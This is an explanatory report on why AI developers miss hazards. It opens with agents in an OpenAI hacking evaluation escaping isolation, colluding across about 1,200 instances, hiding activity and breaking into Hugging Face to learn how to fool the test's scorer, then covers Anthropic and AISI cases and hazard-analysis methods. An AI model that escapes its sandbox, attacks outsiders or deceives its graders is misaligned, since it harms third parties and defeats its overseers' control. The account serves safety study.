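In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was running in an internal test broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. Unlike the agents that deleted live data, these models were not working for customers. The case still counts as hazardous behaviour in use because the models acted on the working computers of a company that had no part in the test.

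### What the test measured and assumed

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, an agent attacks a program prepared for the exercise and must retrieve a hidden piece of information called a flag to prove success. The results help a developer decide which safeguards a model needs before release. To find the upper limit of its models' ability, OpenAI switched off safeguards that its products have and let some agents reason for far longer than those products allow.

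With those safeguards off, the test was safe only if the agents could not reach anything outside it. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said its tests run in a "highly isolated environment". The agents had no direct internet access and were supposed to work without contact with each other.

The test's design also assumed that the tasks could be solved. ExploitGym's creators had said that some might be impossible, and OpenAI's later investigation found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of them. Those tasks may still be solvable, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents an impossible task. The three investigators, from METR and the research organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and read agents' transcripts from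 about a week in July. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say that they noted any removal important to their conclusions.

### From the break-in to OpenAI's statement

The agents left the test environment, broke into Hugging Face's systems and hid some of their activity. They obtained passwords and other credentials, a limited amount of private data and four private collections of code. OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its own models were responsible.

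| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its data was affected |
| 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate the test and begin stopping it |
| 20 | OpenAI connects the test with the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI states publicly that its models were responsible |

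Hugging Face had worked out that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the attack, but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

Some people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem earlier. In late May a team noticed an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, which OpenAI repaired before resuming the tests on 7 July. The leaders who handled the outage did not realise how important the messages were.

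The agents may also have affected other organisations before July. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) traced agents' activity on a public web service back to at least 6 March. They found three attempts to hack providers of public data, including an Australian government website, and linked at least some of the activity to agents that others had attributed to OpenAI.

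### Impossible tasks and an automatic scorer

Reward hacking, which had led GPT-4o to flatter its users, was also a main cause of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an early example from about a decade ago, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to keep collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course. In the training that led to the research prototype, one agent had to recreate a program it was not supposed to see, but it obtained the original and copied it. The copy earned a high reward, so training made such behaviour more likely.

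A simple calculation shows why impossible tasks encourage cheating. Suppose that, in training, a pass earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, including an honest report that the task can't be done. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability h and a cheat with probability c, cheating earns more on average whenever

c > h.

On an impossible task, h is 0, so trying a cheat that works once in 1,000 attempts still earns more reward on average than stopping. A model trained on many such tasks may keep looking for a cheat during a test, even though it learns nothing from the test.

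The messages between agents fit this explanation. About 1,200 agents that should have worked alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved, which are only 22% of the test. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

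(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Part of this difference may be because an agent that solves its task stops working and has no more reason to ask for help. This also makes unsolvable tasks hazardous, because agents keep running when they have nothing legitimate left to try.

Letting the agents work and reason for a long time made this worse. OpenAI found that agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to probe the limits of their environment and join the exchange of messages. The same models could have looked much safer in a shorter test.

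Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. OpenAI had first thought that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They then assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating.

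OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the break-in did not improve the agents' scores. The missing check also meant that a cheating agent could pass, in which case a high score would have been weak evidence of the ability OpenAI wanted to measure.

OpenAI now plans to reward models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the calculation above, this would give stopping a value greater than 0. But whoever sets the reward must know which tasks are impossible, and nobody seems to have known this for the 198. If a model also earned points for giving up on tasks that were merely hard, it might learn to give up too soon.

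### Similar incidents in other tests

OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the test environments.

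Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the test's fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by then had not noticed anything.

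Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a failure to make models act as their developers intend), reasoning that the models had believed what they were told. This is the reverse of evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested.

In a later assessment, which also disclosed a fourth incident from January 2026, Anthropic said that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped by itself in July continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its restraint may have been luck. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues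 that nobody had authorised the attack.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, reports a similar incident. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. In 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test, agents had acted against real people or organisations on the internet. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to the institute's technical paper, which Willison quotes.

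Similar events occurred in October 2026, about three months after OpenAI's statement made the hazard public. Agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and impersonated staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events involving the company Trajectory Labs during an outside alignment evaluation. The agents accessed no private data, so these were near misses.

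### Faulty aims or faulty test design

Many commentators read the incidents as a warning about AI models' goals. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", and Cotra, one of the three investigators, used the same phrase on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The blogger Zvi argues in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that alignment was the important failure in Anthropic's cases too, because a model should not attack a target it ought to know is real.

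The agents' written reasoning supports this reading. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unethical and outside their task, but joined in because it might help the others to cheat. Of 533 agents exchanging messages while the attack was growing, more than 90% soon took part. A few refused, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". Agents in the same position therefore had the information they needed to refuse.

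On the other reading, these were failures of ordinary test design. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" as an anthropomorphism that obscures other important issues. OpenAI had combined impossible tasks, very long runs and weakened safeguards, and did not use its monitoring of models' reasoning on these tests. Anthropic's models did not have to break out, and their instructions did not say which systems were off limits. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that the instructions in OpenAI's test remain unknown.

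Experiments after the incidents help to separate the two explanations. OpenAI tested how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks in different set-ups. The rate could fall to less than a hundredth of the rate in the research set-up when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's ordinary products. Anthropic instead compared models in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time.

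Test design and the models' training therefore both matter. The drop in OpenAI's experiment is much larger, but the two figures come from different tests and do not measure how much each cause contributed. Simulations may also fail to predict what a model does on real systems.

The warning about aims is sound if stated narrowly. Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned exercises. In OpenAI's test, some agents set their own tasks aside to gather access and credentials for the group, but the attempts at concealment that Wijk and colleagues saw were meant to fool the automatic scorer, not people. The evidence shows that the models would harm outsiders to get a test result, which is serious even without a hidden plan.

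Anthropic says better isolation would have prevented its incidents. It is a less complete solution for OpenAI, whose agents found previously unknown weaknesses in the barriers around them. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Testing as a use with its own failure modes

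Testing a system for hazards is also a way of using it, and the test can go wrong in its own ways. Testers often run a model under conditions that no customer would have, because they want to know what it can do without safeguards. Evidence that the finished product is safe is little help in predicting how the model will behave under those conditions. It is now well documented that an agent with a long budget, an unsolvable task and a route to the internet may attack real systems.

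Developers can look for that combination before they start a test. They can check every route to the internet, confirm that each task has a solution and state which systems are off limits, then watch the agents as they work. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying the incident.

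If OpenAI had kept every safeguard on, it would have learned less about what its models could do, and if it had run no test, customers or criminals might have discovered the same abilities first. The incident is therefore not a reason to test less. But withholding a model from release protects outsiders only if the model cannot reach their systems during testing.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress on 23 July, cites the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger, but apparently would not have required OpenAI to report it. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, developers would have to report certain serious events, but not those that happen during structured tests. The draft carries the date 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

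## Why the developers did not know

No developer in the five cases wanted the harm, and in most of them somebody could have found the fault beforehand by running a test or comparing existing records.

| Case | Intended use | What happened | What was unknown | Who could have known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's robotaxis | Ordinary trips on public roads | Cars passed loading school buses, and one drove into flood water | How the cars would respond to a loading bus after an update, or to deep water on a fast road | Waymo, by simulating both situations |
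| Epic's sepsis model | Warning hospital staff of sepsis | Hundreds of hospitals used it for this | How many patients it found before doctors suspected sepsis | Epic, or any hospital that compared the scores with its records |
| GPT-4o | Almost any conversation | An update flattered users, some of them in distress | How strongly the update flattered people, and with what effect over long conversations | OpenAI, whose staff had already discussed sycophancy |
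| Coding agents | Building and maintaining software | Agents deleted live databases | That an agent's permissions reached live data | Replit in its own case; PocketOS, Cursor and Railway each knew a part in the other |
| OpenAI's hacking test | Measuring models' abilities in isolation | Agents broke into Hugging Face | That agents could get out, and would attack outsiders to pass a test | OpenAI, whose staff had seen unauthorised messages and an alert |

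The last column relies on hindsight, which makes dangers easier to see than they were at the time. But the reasons these developers did not know about them are common to much of the AI industry.

### Uses without a specification

Nobody can list every condition a chatbot must handle, as a manufacturer can for a stepladder by specifying the loads it must bear and the floors it must stand on. If a tester distinguished only 50 tasks, 20 languages, ten kinds of user and five lengths of conversation, there would be 50,000 combinations to check. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts, concludes that this diversity makes it very difficult to design tests that anticipate every failure.

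Developers therefore learn about many uses from their records after release. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, used software to classify more than a million messages. Nearly 80% of the messages asked for practical guidance, information or help with writing. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% of the total in the year to June 2025. Only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection, but that is some 340 million of the about 18 billion messages people were sending each week. In 2025, Anthropic classified 2.9% of conversations with Claude as seeking emotional support, personal advice or companionship.

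A use with a 2% share is easy to leave out of a test plan. But the ChatGPT sample goes back to May 2024, so OpenAI had the records to count such uses well before the April 2025 update.

Products with a narrow purpose are also used in ways their developers did not plan. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) cites records showing that Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches. Poor photographs make the software more likely to pick out the wrong person.

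### Behaviour that nobody wrote

Engineers write the program that trains a model, but not the rules the model follows when it answers. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers in the model until its outputs score well on a mathematical objective, which captures only part of what the developer wants. A language model, for example, first learns to predict the next word of a text, although its developer wants accurate and helpful answers.

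Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to the end of 2025, found no way to calculate from a general-purpose AI system's design when it will fail, as an engineer can roughly calculate from a bridge's drawings what load will break it. Researchers often could not trace how an input led to an output, and their methods for explaining a model's internal workings required major simplifications. Safeguards that a model had learned from examples sometimes failed on small variations. Developers could not have predicted from the design that some models that refused a harmful request would comply when the user put it in the past tense or wrote in a language that was rare in the training data.

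Learned behaviour does not explain every case. Epic's staff could read every weight in the first sepsis model, but the way Epic had defined sepsis in the training data made the model's reported accuracy misleading.

Bad data also undermined a formula that Idaho used to set limits on assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. According to Raji and colleagues, the state's team had to discard two-thirds of its historical records because of errors, then built the formula from the rest. Outsiders could not inspect the formula because the state called it a trade secret until a court ordered its disclosure, not because the mathematics was hard to understand.

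### The evaluation gap

Good results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap. It can be written as the difference between two failure rates:

Σ a(u)·p(u) − Σ t(u)·q(u) = Σ [a(u) − t(u)]·q(u) + Σ a(u)·[p(u) − q(u)].

Here a(u) is use u's share of actual use, and t(u) is its share of the test. The system's failure rate at u is p(u) in practice and q(u) in the test. The first sum on the right is the error from testing the wrong mixture of uses. The second is the error from the system behaving differently in the test, perhaps because it detects that it is being tested.

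Suppose a chatbot fails in 1 of every 1,000 short conversations and 50 of every 1,000 long ones, both in testing and in use. If 99% of the test conversations are short, the measured failure rate is 0.15%. If 20% of real conversations are long, the actual rate is 1.08%, about seven times higher. These numbers are invented, but testing a different mix of conversations can be enough to produce a large gap, even if the tester measures the failure rate for each kind correctly.

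The gap can also go the other way, as it probably does in OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests of data deletion and mental health conversations.

Bengio and colleagues describe a study that resembles the GPT-4o case. Researchers trained language models to sound warmer, which made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed similar to those of more reliable models, so a developer who compared only the benchmarks would have seen no reason to hold back the warmer version. In another study, researchers examined more than 300,000 real medical interactions and found that models with strong benchmark results had given some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

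A benchmark may also measure the wrong thing. A model can sometimes answer multiple-choice questions by a shortcut, without the ability the test is supposed to measure. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its software translated Chinese news into English as accurately as people. According to Raji and colleagues, outside researchers found that the claim did not hold when judges could see the surrounding sentences, or when the comparison was with expert translators. People usually translate whole documents, so the original test left out context that matters in nearly every real use.

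*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) similarly criticises tests that grade one reply at a time, because each reply in a long conversation may look acceptable while the conversation as a whole becomes dangerous. It recommends grading whole conversations, which takes more work because the tester has to generate or collect many turns for each result.

*A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, describes an emerging consensus across countries that the gap exists. Agreeing on its size would require data from both evaluations and actual use, and developers usually keep the data on actual use to themselves.

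### Knowledge divided between companies

Most AI agents combine the work of several companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Breeze, a platform from the software company HubSpot that businesses use to set up sales and support agents. OpenAI supplies the models, HubSpot connects them to tools, and each business decides what its agent will do. No single company has all the information needed to predict a failure, because HubSpot cannot anticipate everything its customers will set up and the customers cannot inspect how the model behaves.

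Companies could close part of this gap by publishing what they know. For the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues checked public documents on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. They found no internal safety test results for 25 of the agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. The index has eight safety fields for each agent, and 135 of the 240 entries were empty. Only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to the index's website.

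A safety report on the underlying model is a poor substitute for testing the whole system. Replit's agent could delete a live database because of the permissions Replit had given it, and nobody could have discovered this by testing the model alone.

The researchers recorded only public information, so a company with an empty field may still have run tests. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers offered substantive comments. Disclosure does not guarantee safety. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, and a user later alleged that it had deleted about 48,000 files. Still, a customer who can read the test results knows which failures the developer has looked for.

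The companies that build the underlying models also leave much undisclosed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of them on 100 kinds of information they might disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

Part of the fall in scores comes from a change of method. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers updated the indicators, made several of them stricter and added new companies. But the new companies cannot account for the whole fall, because the scores of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI also fell, by 2 to 37 points. In some instances, a company had stopped publishing certain information.

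Wan and colleagues found that companies were especially secretive about how people use their models after release. Deployers and outside testers need this information to choose realistic tests. Most companies published evaluations, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. If the answers were in the training data, the score is a poor measure of how the model will handle new questions.

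A warning can also fail to reach the person who needs it. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's facial recognition service, Rekognition, on photographs of members of Congress, and the software falsely matched 28 of them with police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should set the software to report only matches with at least 95% or 99% confidence. Raji and colleagues point out that Amazon's own marketing had used 80% or 85%, that the advice to change the setting was buried in manuals, and that at least one police customer did not know about it.

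Users know even less than developers, and experience may mislead them. Kasneci and Kasneci describe how people come to rely on a system after many satisfactory results, although those results are weak evidence about rare, severe failures. A programmer whose agent has finished 200 tasks without trouble may see little reason to check its permissions before the next one.

### Competition and weak warnings

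A developer that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less cautious rival. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models from months to days. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

Competition also changes how a company responds to a weak warning. Suppose that a delay would cost the developer C, that the warning is correct with probability w, and that a release would then cause harm worth L, of which the developer would bear only a share s. The delay is worthwhile for the developer if

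s · w · L > C,

but for everyone together it is worthwhile if w · L > C. If the delay costs $1 million, the harm would be $50 million and the developer would bear a tenth of it, the developer has reason to wait only if w exceeds 20%. Counting the harm to everybody, 2% would be enough. The figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out the benefits that users lose by waiting. But it shows how a rational company could dismiss a warning that the people at risk would want it to take seriously. Stronger competition raises C, and so raises the level of certainty the company demands.

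Bengio and colleagues argue that s may be small because many harms fall on third parties, are spread across many people or appear late, and because courts have not settled who is liable when a model's developer, an application's builder and a deployer all contributed to the harm.

Companies sometimes act on uncertain warnings. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The potential harm was enormous, which justified acting even though its probability was uncertain. Some of OpenAI's testers said the GPT-4o update "felt" slightly off, but a remark like that suggests a much smaller harm and is easier to dismiss. Competition may plausibly have influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update, but in its account the company attributes the decision to good test results and user ratings.

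### Unknowable, unexamined and accepted dangers

"The developers did not know" can describe three situations. Sometimes nobody could have known, because no affordable test or existing record would have revealed the danger. Often the information was available but nobody looked for it. In other cases the developers knew and released the system anyway.

None of the five cases was clearly an unknowable danger. The attack on Hugging Face comes closest, because OpenAI's agents escaped through weaknesses that nobody had known about. But in late May staff had noticed an agent reaching the internet without permission, so they could have foreseen an escape, though not the route it would take.

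Epic's model is a clear example of an unexamined danger, because the company and its customers already had the records they needed to check it. Testing can reveal a fault even when the fault is hard to prevent. Nest Labs sold a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that people could silence by waving at it. The company discovered in testing that other movements might switch the alarm off by accident, and the product was recalled in 2014.

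When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, it knew from its own measurements that the model destroyed users' data more often than its predecessor. Releasing a product with a known danger isn't always wrong. Ladder makers, for example, know that some customers will fall. But the people at risk should know enough to protect themselves, and OpenAI's general warning was too vague for that.

A developer may also fail to foresee a danger and later accept it knowingly. Waymo apparently did not foresee that its update would send cars past school buses. When it refused the Austin school district's request to keep its cars off the road at school times, it accepted a danger that others had pointed out, even if it believed that the repair had worked.

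The misuse of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, was foreseeable. In late December 2025 users began asking it to edit photographs of real people into sexualised images, and it posted the results as public replies. Atherton records that the images reportedly showed adults and minors without their consent. The same roundup lists seven earlier incidents, the first in October 2024, in which people reportedly used AI to make fake sexual images of school pupils, so the demand for such images was already known. In January 2026 X restricted edits to photographs of real people, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission each opened a formal investigation, which is not a finding that the company broke the law.

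### The assumption that deployed AI works

One reason nobody looks is that buyers, critics and regulators assume the product works. Raji and colleagues argue that most debate about AI rests on this assumption. People ask whether a system is fair, whether it explains its decisions or whether criminals might misuse it, but not whether it does its job. Audits of hiring software, for instance, often check whether it selects applicants from different groups at similar rates, but rarely whether it can identify good employees. A product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its drawbacks, and should not be on the market.

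Raji and colleagues examined 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the failure of an AI or data-driven product reportedly caused harm. Some products were built for impossible tasks, such as identifying criminals from their faces. Others had design faults, failed in real conditions, or could not do what the seller claimed.

The testing company ETS used voice recognition to find people who had sat English exams for someone else. The software and its operators classed 97% of 58,459 tests taken in the UK as suspicious (58% as "invalid" and 39% as "questionable"). A rate that high should have raised doubts about the method. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check it and did not at that stage ask an expert, but it began cancelling the visas of people with "invalid" tests. Later estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%.

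Like other incident records, these cases show that faulty products reach the market and hurt people, but not how often. Whether a product works is also a matter of degree. Epic's first model ranked patients fairly well at some hospitals and poorly at others, and Waymo's cars have few crashes overall but drove past school buses that were loading passengers.

Part of the argument is out of date. In 2022 Raji and colleagues called it extremely premature to worry about AI so intelligent that people lose control of it, since that danger requires systems that work. The attack on Hugging Face was far from a permanent loss of control, but it succeeded partly because OpenAI's agents were very good at hacking.

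Kasneci and Kasneci take nearly the opposite view. They argue that organisations rarely adopt a system on a large scale if it looks obviously broken, so the more dangerous system is one that works well enough for people to trust it routinely. Their perspective article does not measure how common either kind of failure is, and the ETS case shows that an organisation may act even on results that look absurd. Still, both views are reasons to ask for which uses, and under what conditions, somebody has checked that the system works.

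### The objection from hindsight

One objection to everything said so far about what developers could have known is that accidents always look foreseeable afterwards. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect in 1975. Participants read about a little-known 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Those told that a particular outcome had occurred gave it a higher probability, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know.

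The same bias affects memory. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to predict what would happen on President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When the students later tried to recall their predictions, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. An engineer who says after an incident "I always had a bad feeling about that release" may likewise be sincerely misremembering.

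Hindsight also hides false alarms. Suppose testers express unease about 40 of 100 releases, and two releases go badly, both among those 40. An investigator who starts from the two failures will find a warning before each and may conclude that the company ignored clear signs. But at the time, a release with a warning had only a 5% chance (2 in 40) of going badly. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its testers found earlier models slightly off and nothing went wrong afterwards.

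The objection is weaker where somebody recorded the danger before the event. ExploitGym had said that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI published its figures on destroyed data the day before Matt Shumer lost his files. Hindsight cannot have produced those statements, but it may make them seem more specific than they were, because neither predicted the particular event that followed.

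The best reply is for developers to write their predictions down beforehand. A useful prediction names the behaviour, the conditions, the expected frequency and the result that would prove it wrong. For example, "With full access and no sandbox, the model will delete files outside the project in at least one of 1,000 cleanup tasks" can be proved wrong, whereas "The model may sometimes delete things" fits almost any outcome. Developers must also keep the predictions that did not come true, because these show whether a method just predicts every imaginable hazard. Such a method would never miss a hazard, but it would not help developers decide what to repair.

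Written predictions are hard to check because, if a developer believes one and repairs the fault, the harm never happens and the prediction looks mistaken. The developer can still test the prediction by running the unrepaired version in a copy of the real setting, with no live data and no connection to outside systems, and counting how often the predicted behaviour occurs.

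## Hazard analysis before release

A developer can predict some ways a system might fail before there is a working version to test. Engineers do this with hazard analysis, a structured search for ways a system could cause harm in its setting. Researchers have applied three such methods to AI. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts from the system's parts. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team starts from its functions. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the analyst starts from the losses that people want to prevent.

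One imagined system serves as the example for all three. A small online bookseller wants a coding agent to maintain its website. The agent can write code, run commands and connect to two databases. The test database holds copies of old records, and the live one holds customers' orders, names and addresses. A programmer gives the agent tasks, approves its riskier commands and can stop it.

### FMEA and the likelihood score

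Engineers have used FMEA since the 1940s, at first in military technology, as Rismani, Dobbe and Moon recount in *From Silos to Systems* (2024). *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) sets out the usual steps. The analyst lists the system's functions, the ways a part could fail to carry out each one, and the causes and effects of each failure. Each failure then gets three scores, commonly from 1 to 10. Severity (S) measures how bad the effect is, and occurrence (O) how likely the failure is. Detectability (D) is high if the failure is hard to detect. The product of the three is the risk priority number,

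RPN = S × O × D,

and the team usually deals with the highest numbers first. One row of the table for the bookshop's agent might look like this.

| Function | Failure | Cause | Effect | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete test records after a test | The agent deletes the orders in the live database | The model mistakes the live database for the test one | The company no longer knows who has paid for which books | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |

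The company can defend the severity score because it knows roughly what losing the orders would cost, and the detectability score because an agent can erase a database in seconds. It has no similar basis for the likelihood score of 2. A bearing manufacturer can count failures across thousands of bearings, but nobody has run this agent on this website thousands of times. Figures from other companies would come from different tasks and permissions, and a model update could make any count out of date.

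The order of repairs depends on that guess. Suppose another row in the table is for the agent rounding prices wrongly, with scores of 5, 6 and 7 and a priority number of 210. If the team rates the likelihood of the deletion at 2, it fixes the rounding first. If it rates the likelihood at 4, the deletion's priority number is 288 and the team fixes the deletion first.

Multiplying the scores is questionable even when each one is sound, because they are ranks, not amounts. A severity of 10 may be a thousand times as bad as a severity of 5. A rare disaster with scores of 10, 1 and 5 has the same product, 50, as a frequent nuisance with scores of 1, 10 and 5.

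Published examples of risk ratings for AI are also imprecise or unvalidated. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), an illustrative entry on a model that deceives its human reviewers rates the severity as catastrophic and the occurrence as "Low but non-zero", which could mean one chance in ten or one in a billion. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates the severity of agents' failures but describes the ratings as its authors' own illustrations and "not empirically validated risk scores".

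Even without the numbers, the failure, cause and effect listed in the row are enough for a tester to set up the situation and see what the agent does.

### HAZOP and its guidewords

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes HAZOP as a structured form of team brainstorming that dates from the 1960s. The team states what the designers intend a function to do, then applies a fixed set of guidewords, such as "more", "less" and "reverse", to find ways the system could depart from that intention. In a chemical plant, applying "more" to the flow through a pipe might suggest an overflowing tank. The bookshop's team could apply four common guidewords to the function "delete the records that this test created".

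| Guideword | Departure from the design | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| No | The agent deletes nothing | Old records distort the next test |
| More | The agent also deletes records from a colleague's test | The colleague has to repeat a day's work |
| Early | The agent deletes the records before the programmer has saved the results | The programmer has to run the test again |
| Other than | The agent deletes records in the live database | The company loses its orders |

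Only the last row describes a disaster. Guidewords produce many departures that hardly matter, and people have to sort through them. But using them, the team would have had to consider the live database even if nobody had thought of it beforehand.

The method depends on a specific intention. A team can easily say what "more" means when the intention is to delete one test's records, but not when it is to build a chatbot that helps with almost anything. To analyse such a chatbot, the team would first have to choose particular tasks.

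Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*, use a similar set of prompts for each exchange between a person and an AI system. Some concern the person, who may use the output as the designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it. Others concern the machine, such as whether a small change in the input greatly changes its output. They tried the prompts on an imagined assistant that recommends the order in which aircraft should land. They found that its advice might keep changing, or take a busy controller too long to understand, and that the controller might then follow it blindly or stop looking at it. In December 2023, an overloaded controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency, and this event inspired the example. The paper does not compare these findings with anything that happened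 later.

### How STPA works

Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, developed the theory behind STPA in the early 2000s. By then, complex systems were having accidents in which every part worked as designed but the parts interacted dangerously. Waymo's school-bus fault was of this kind, because two sensible features together made cars drive past buses that were loading.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a hazard analysis in four stages. First, the analyst identifies the losses that the people concerned would not accept and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, the analyst draws a diagram of the control structure. A controller is a person, team or program that directs something else. The instructions it gives are called control actions, and the information it gets back is called feedback. Each controller also has a process model,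 which is its understanding of the thing it controls. This model may be wrong.

In the third stage, the analyst asks whether each control action could cause a hazard if the controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. In the last stage, the analyst works out how each unsafe action could occur and uses these scenarios to derive requirements for the design.

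### A worked analysis of the bookshop's agent

The company wants to avoid permanently losing its customers' orders (loss 1) and having outsiders obtain customers' personal data (loss 2). The hazard for loss 1 is that the live orders are damaged or missing and there is no usable backup. The hazard for loss 2 is that a copy containing personal data leaves the company. The control structure has three levels.

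| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | The agent | Give a task, approve or refuse a command, stop the agent | The agent's messages and requests for approval |
| Agent | The two databases | Read, change, copy or delete records | The results of its commands |
| Database host's software | Access and backups | Accept or reject a credential, make or restore a backup | Logs of commands and backups |

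A full analysis puts all four questions to every control action. The next table gives one answer to each question.

| Question | Unsafe action | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe if given? | The agent sends a deletion command to the live database while cleaning up after a test | 1 |
| Unsafe if not given? | The programmer does not stop the agent after it begins to delete live orders | 1 |
| Unsafe if mistimed? | The agent reorganises the live orders before the host's software has finished a backup | 1 |
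| Unsafe if stopped too soon? | The agent stops removing names and addresses halfway through a copy for outside testers | 2 |

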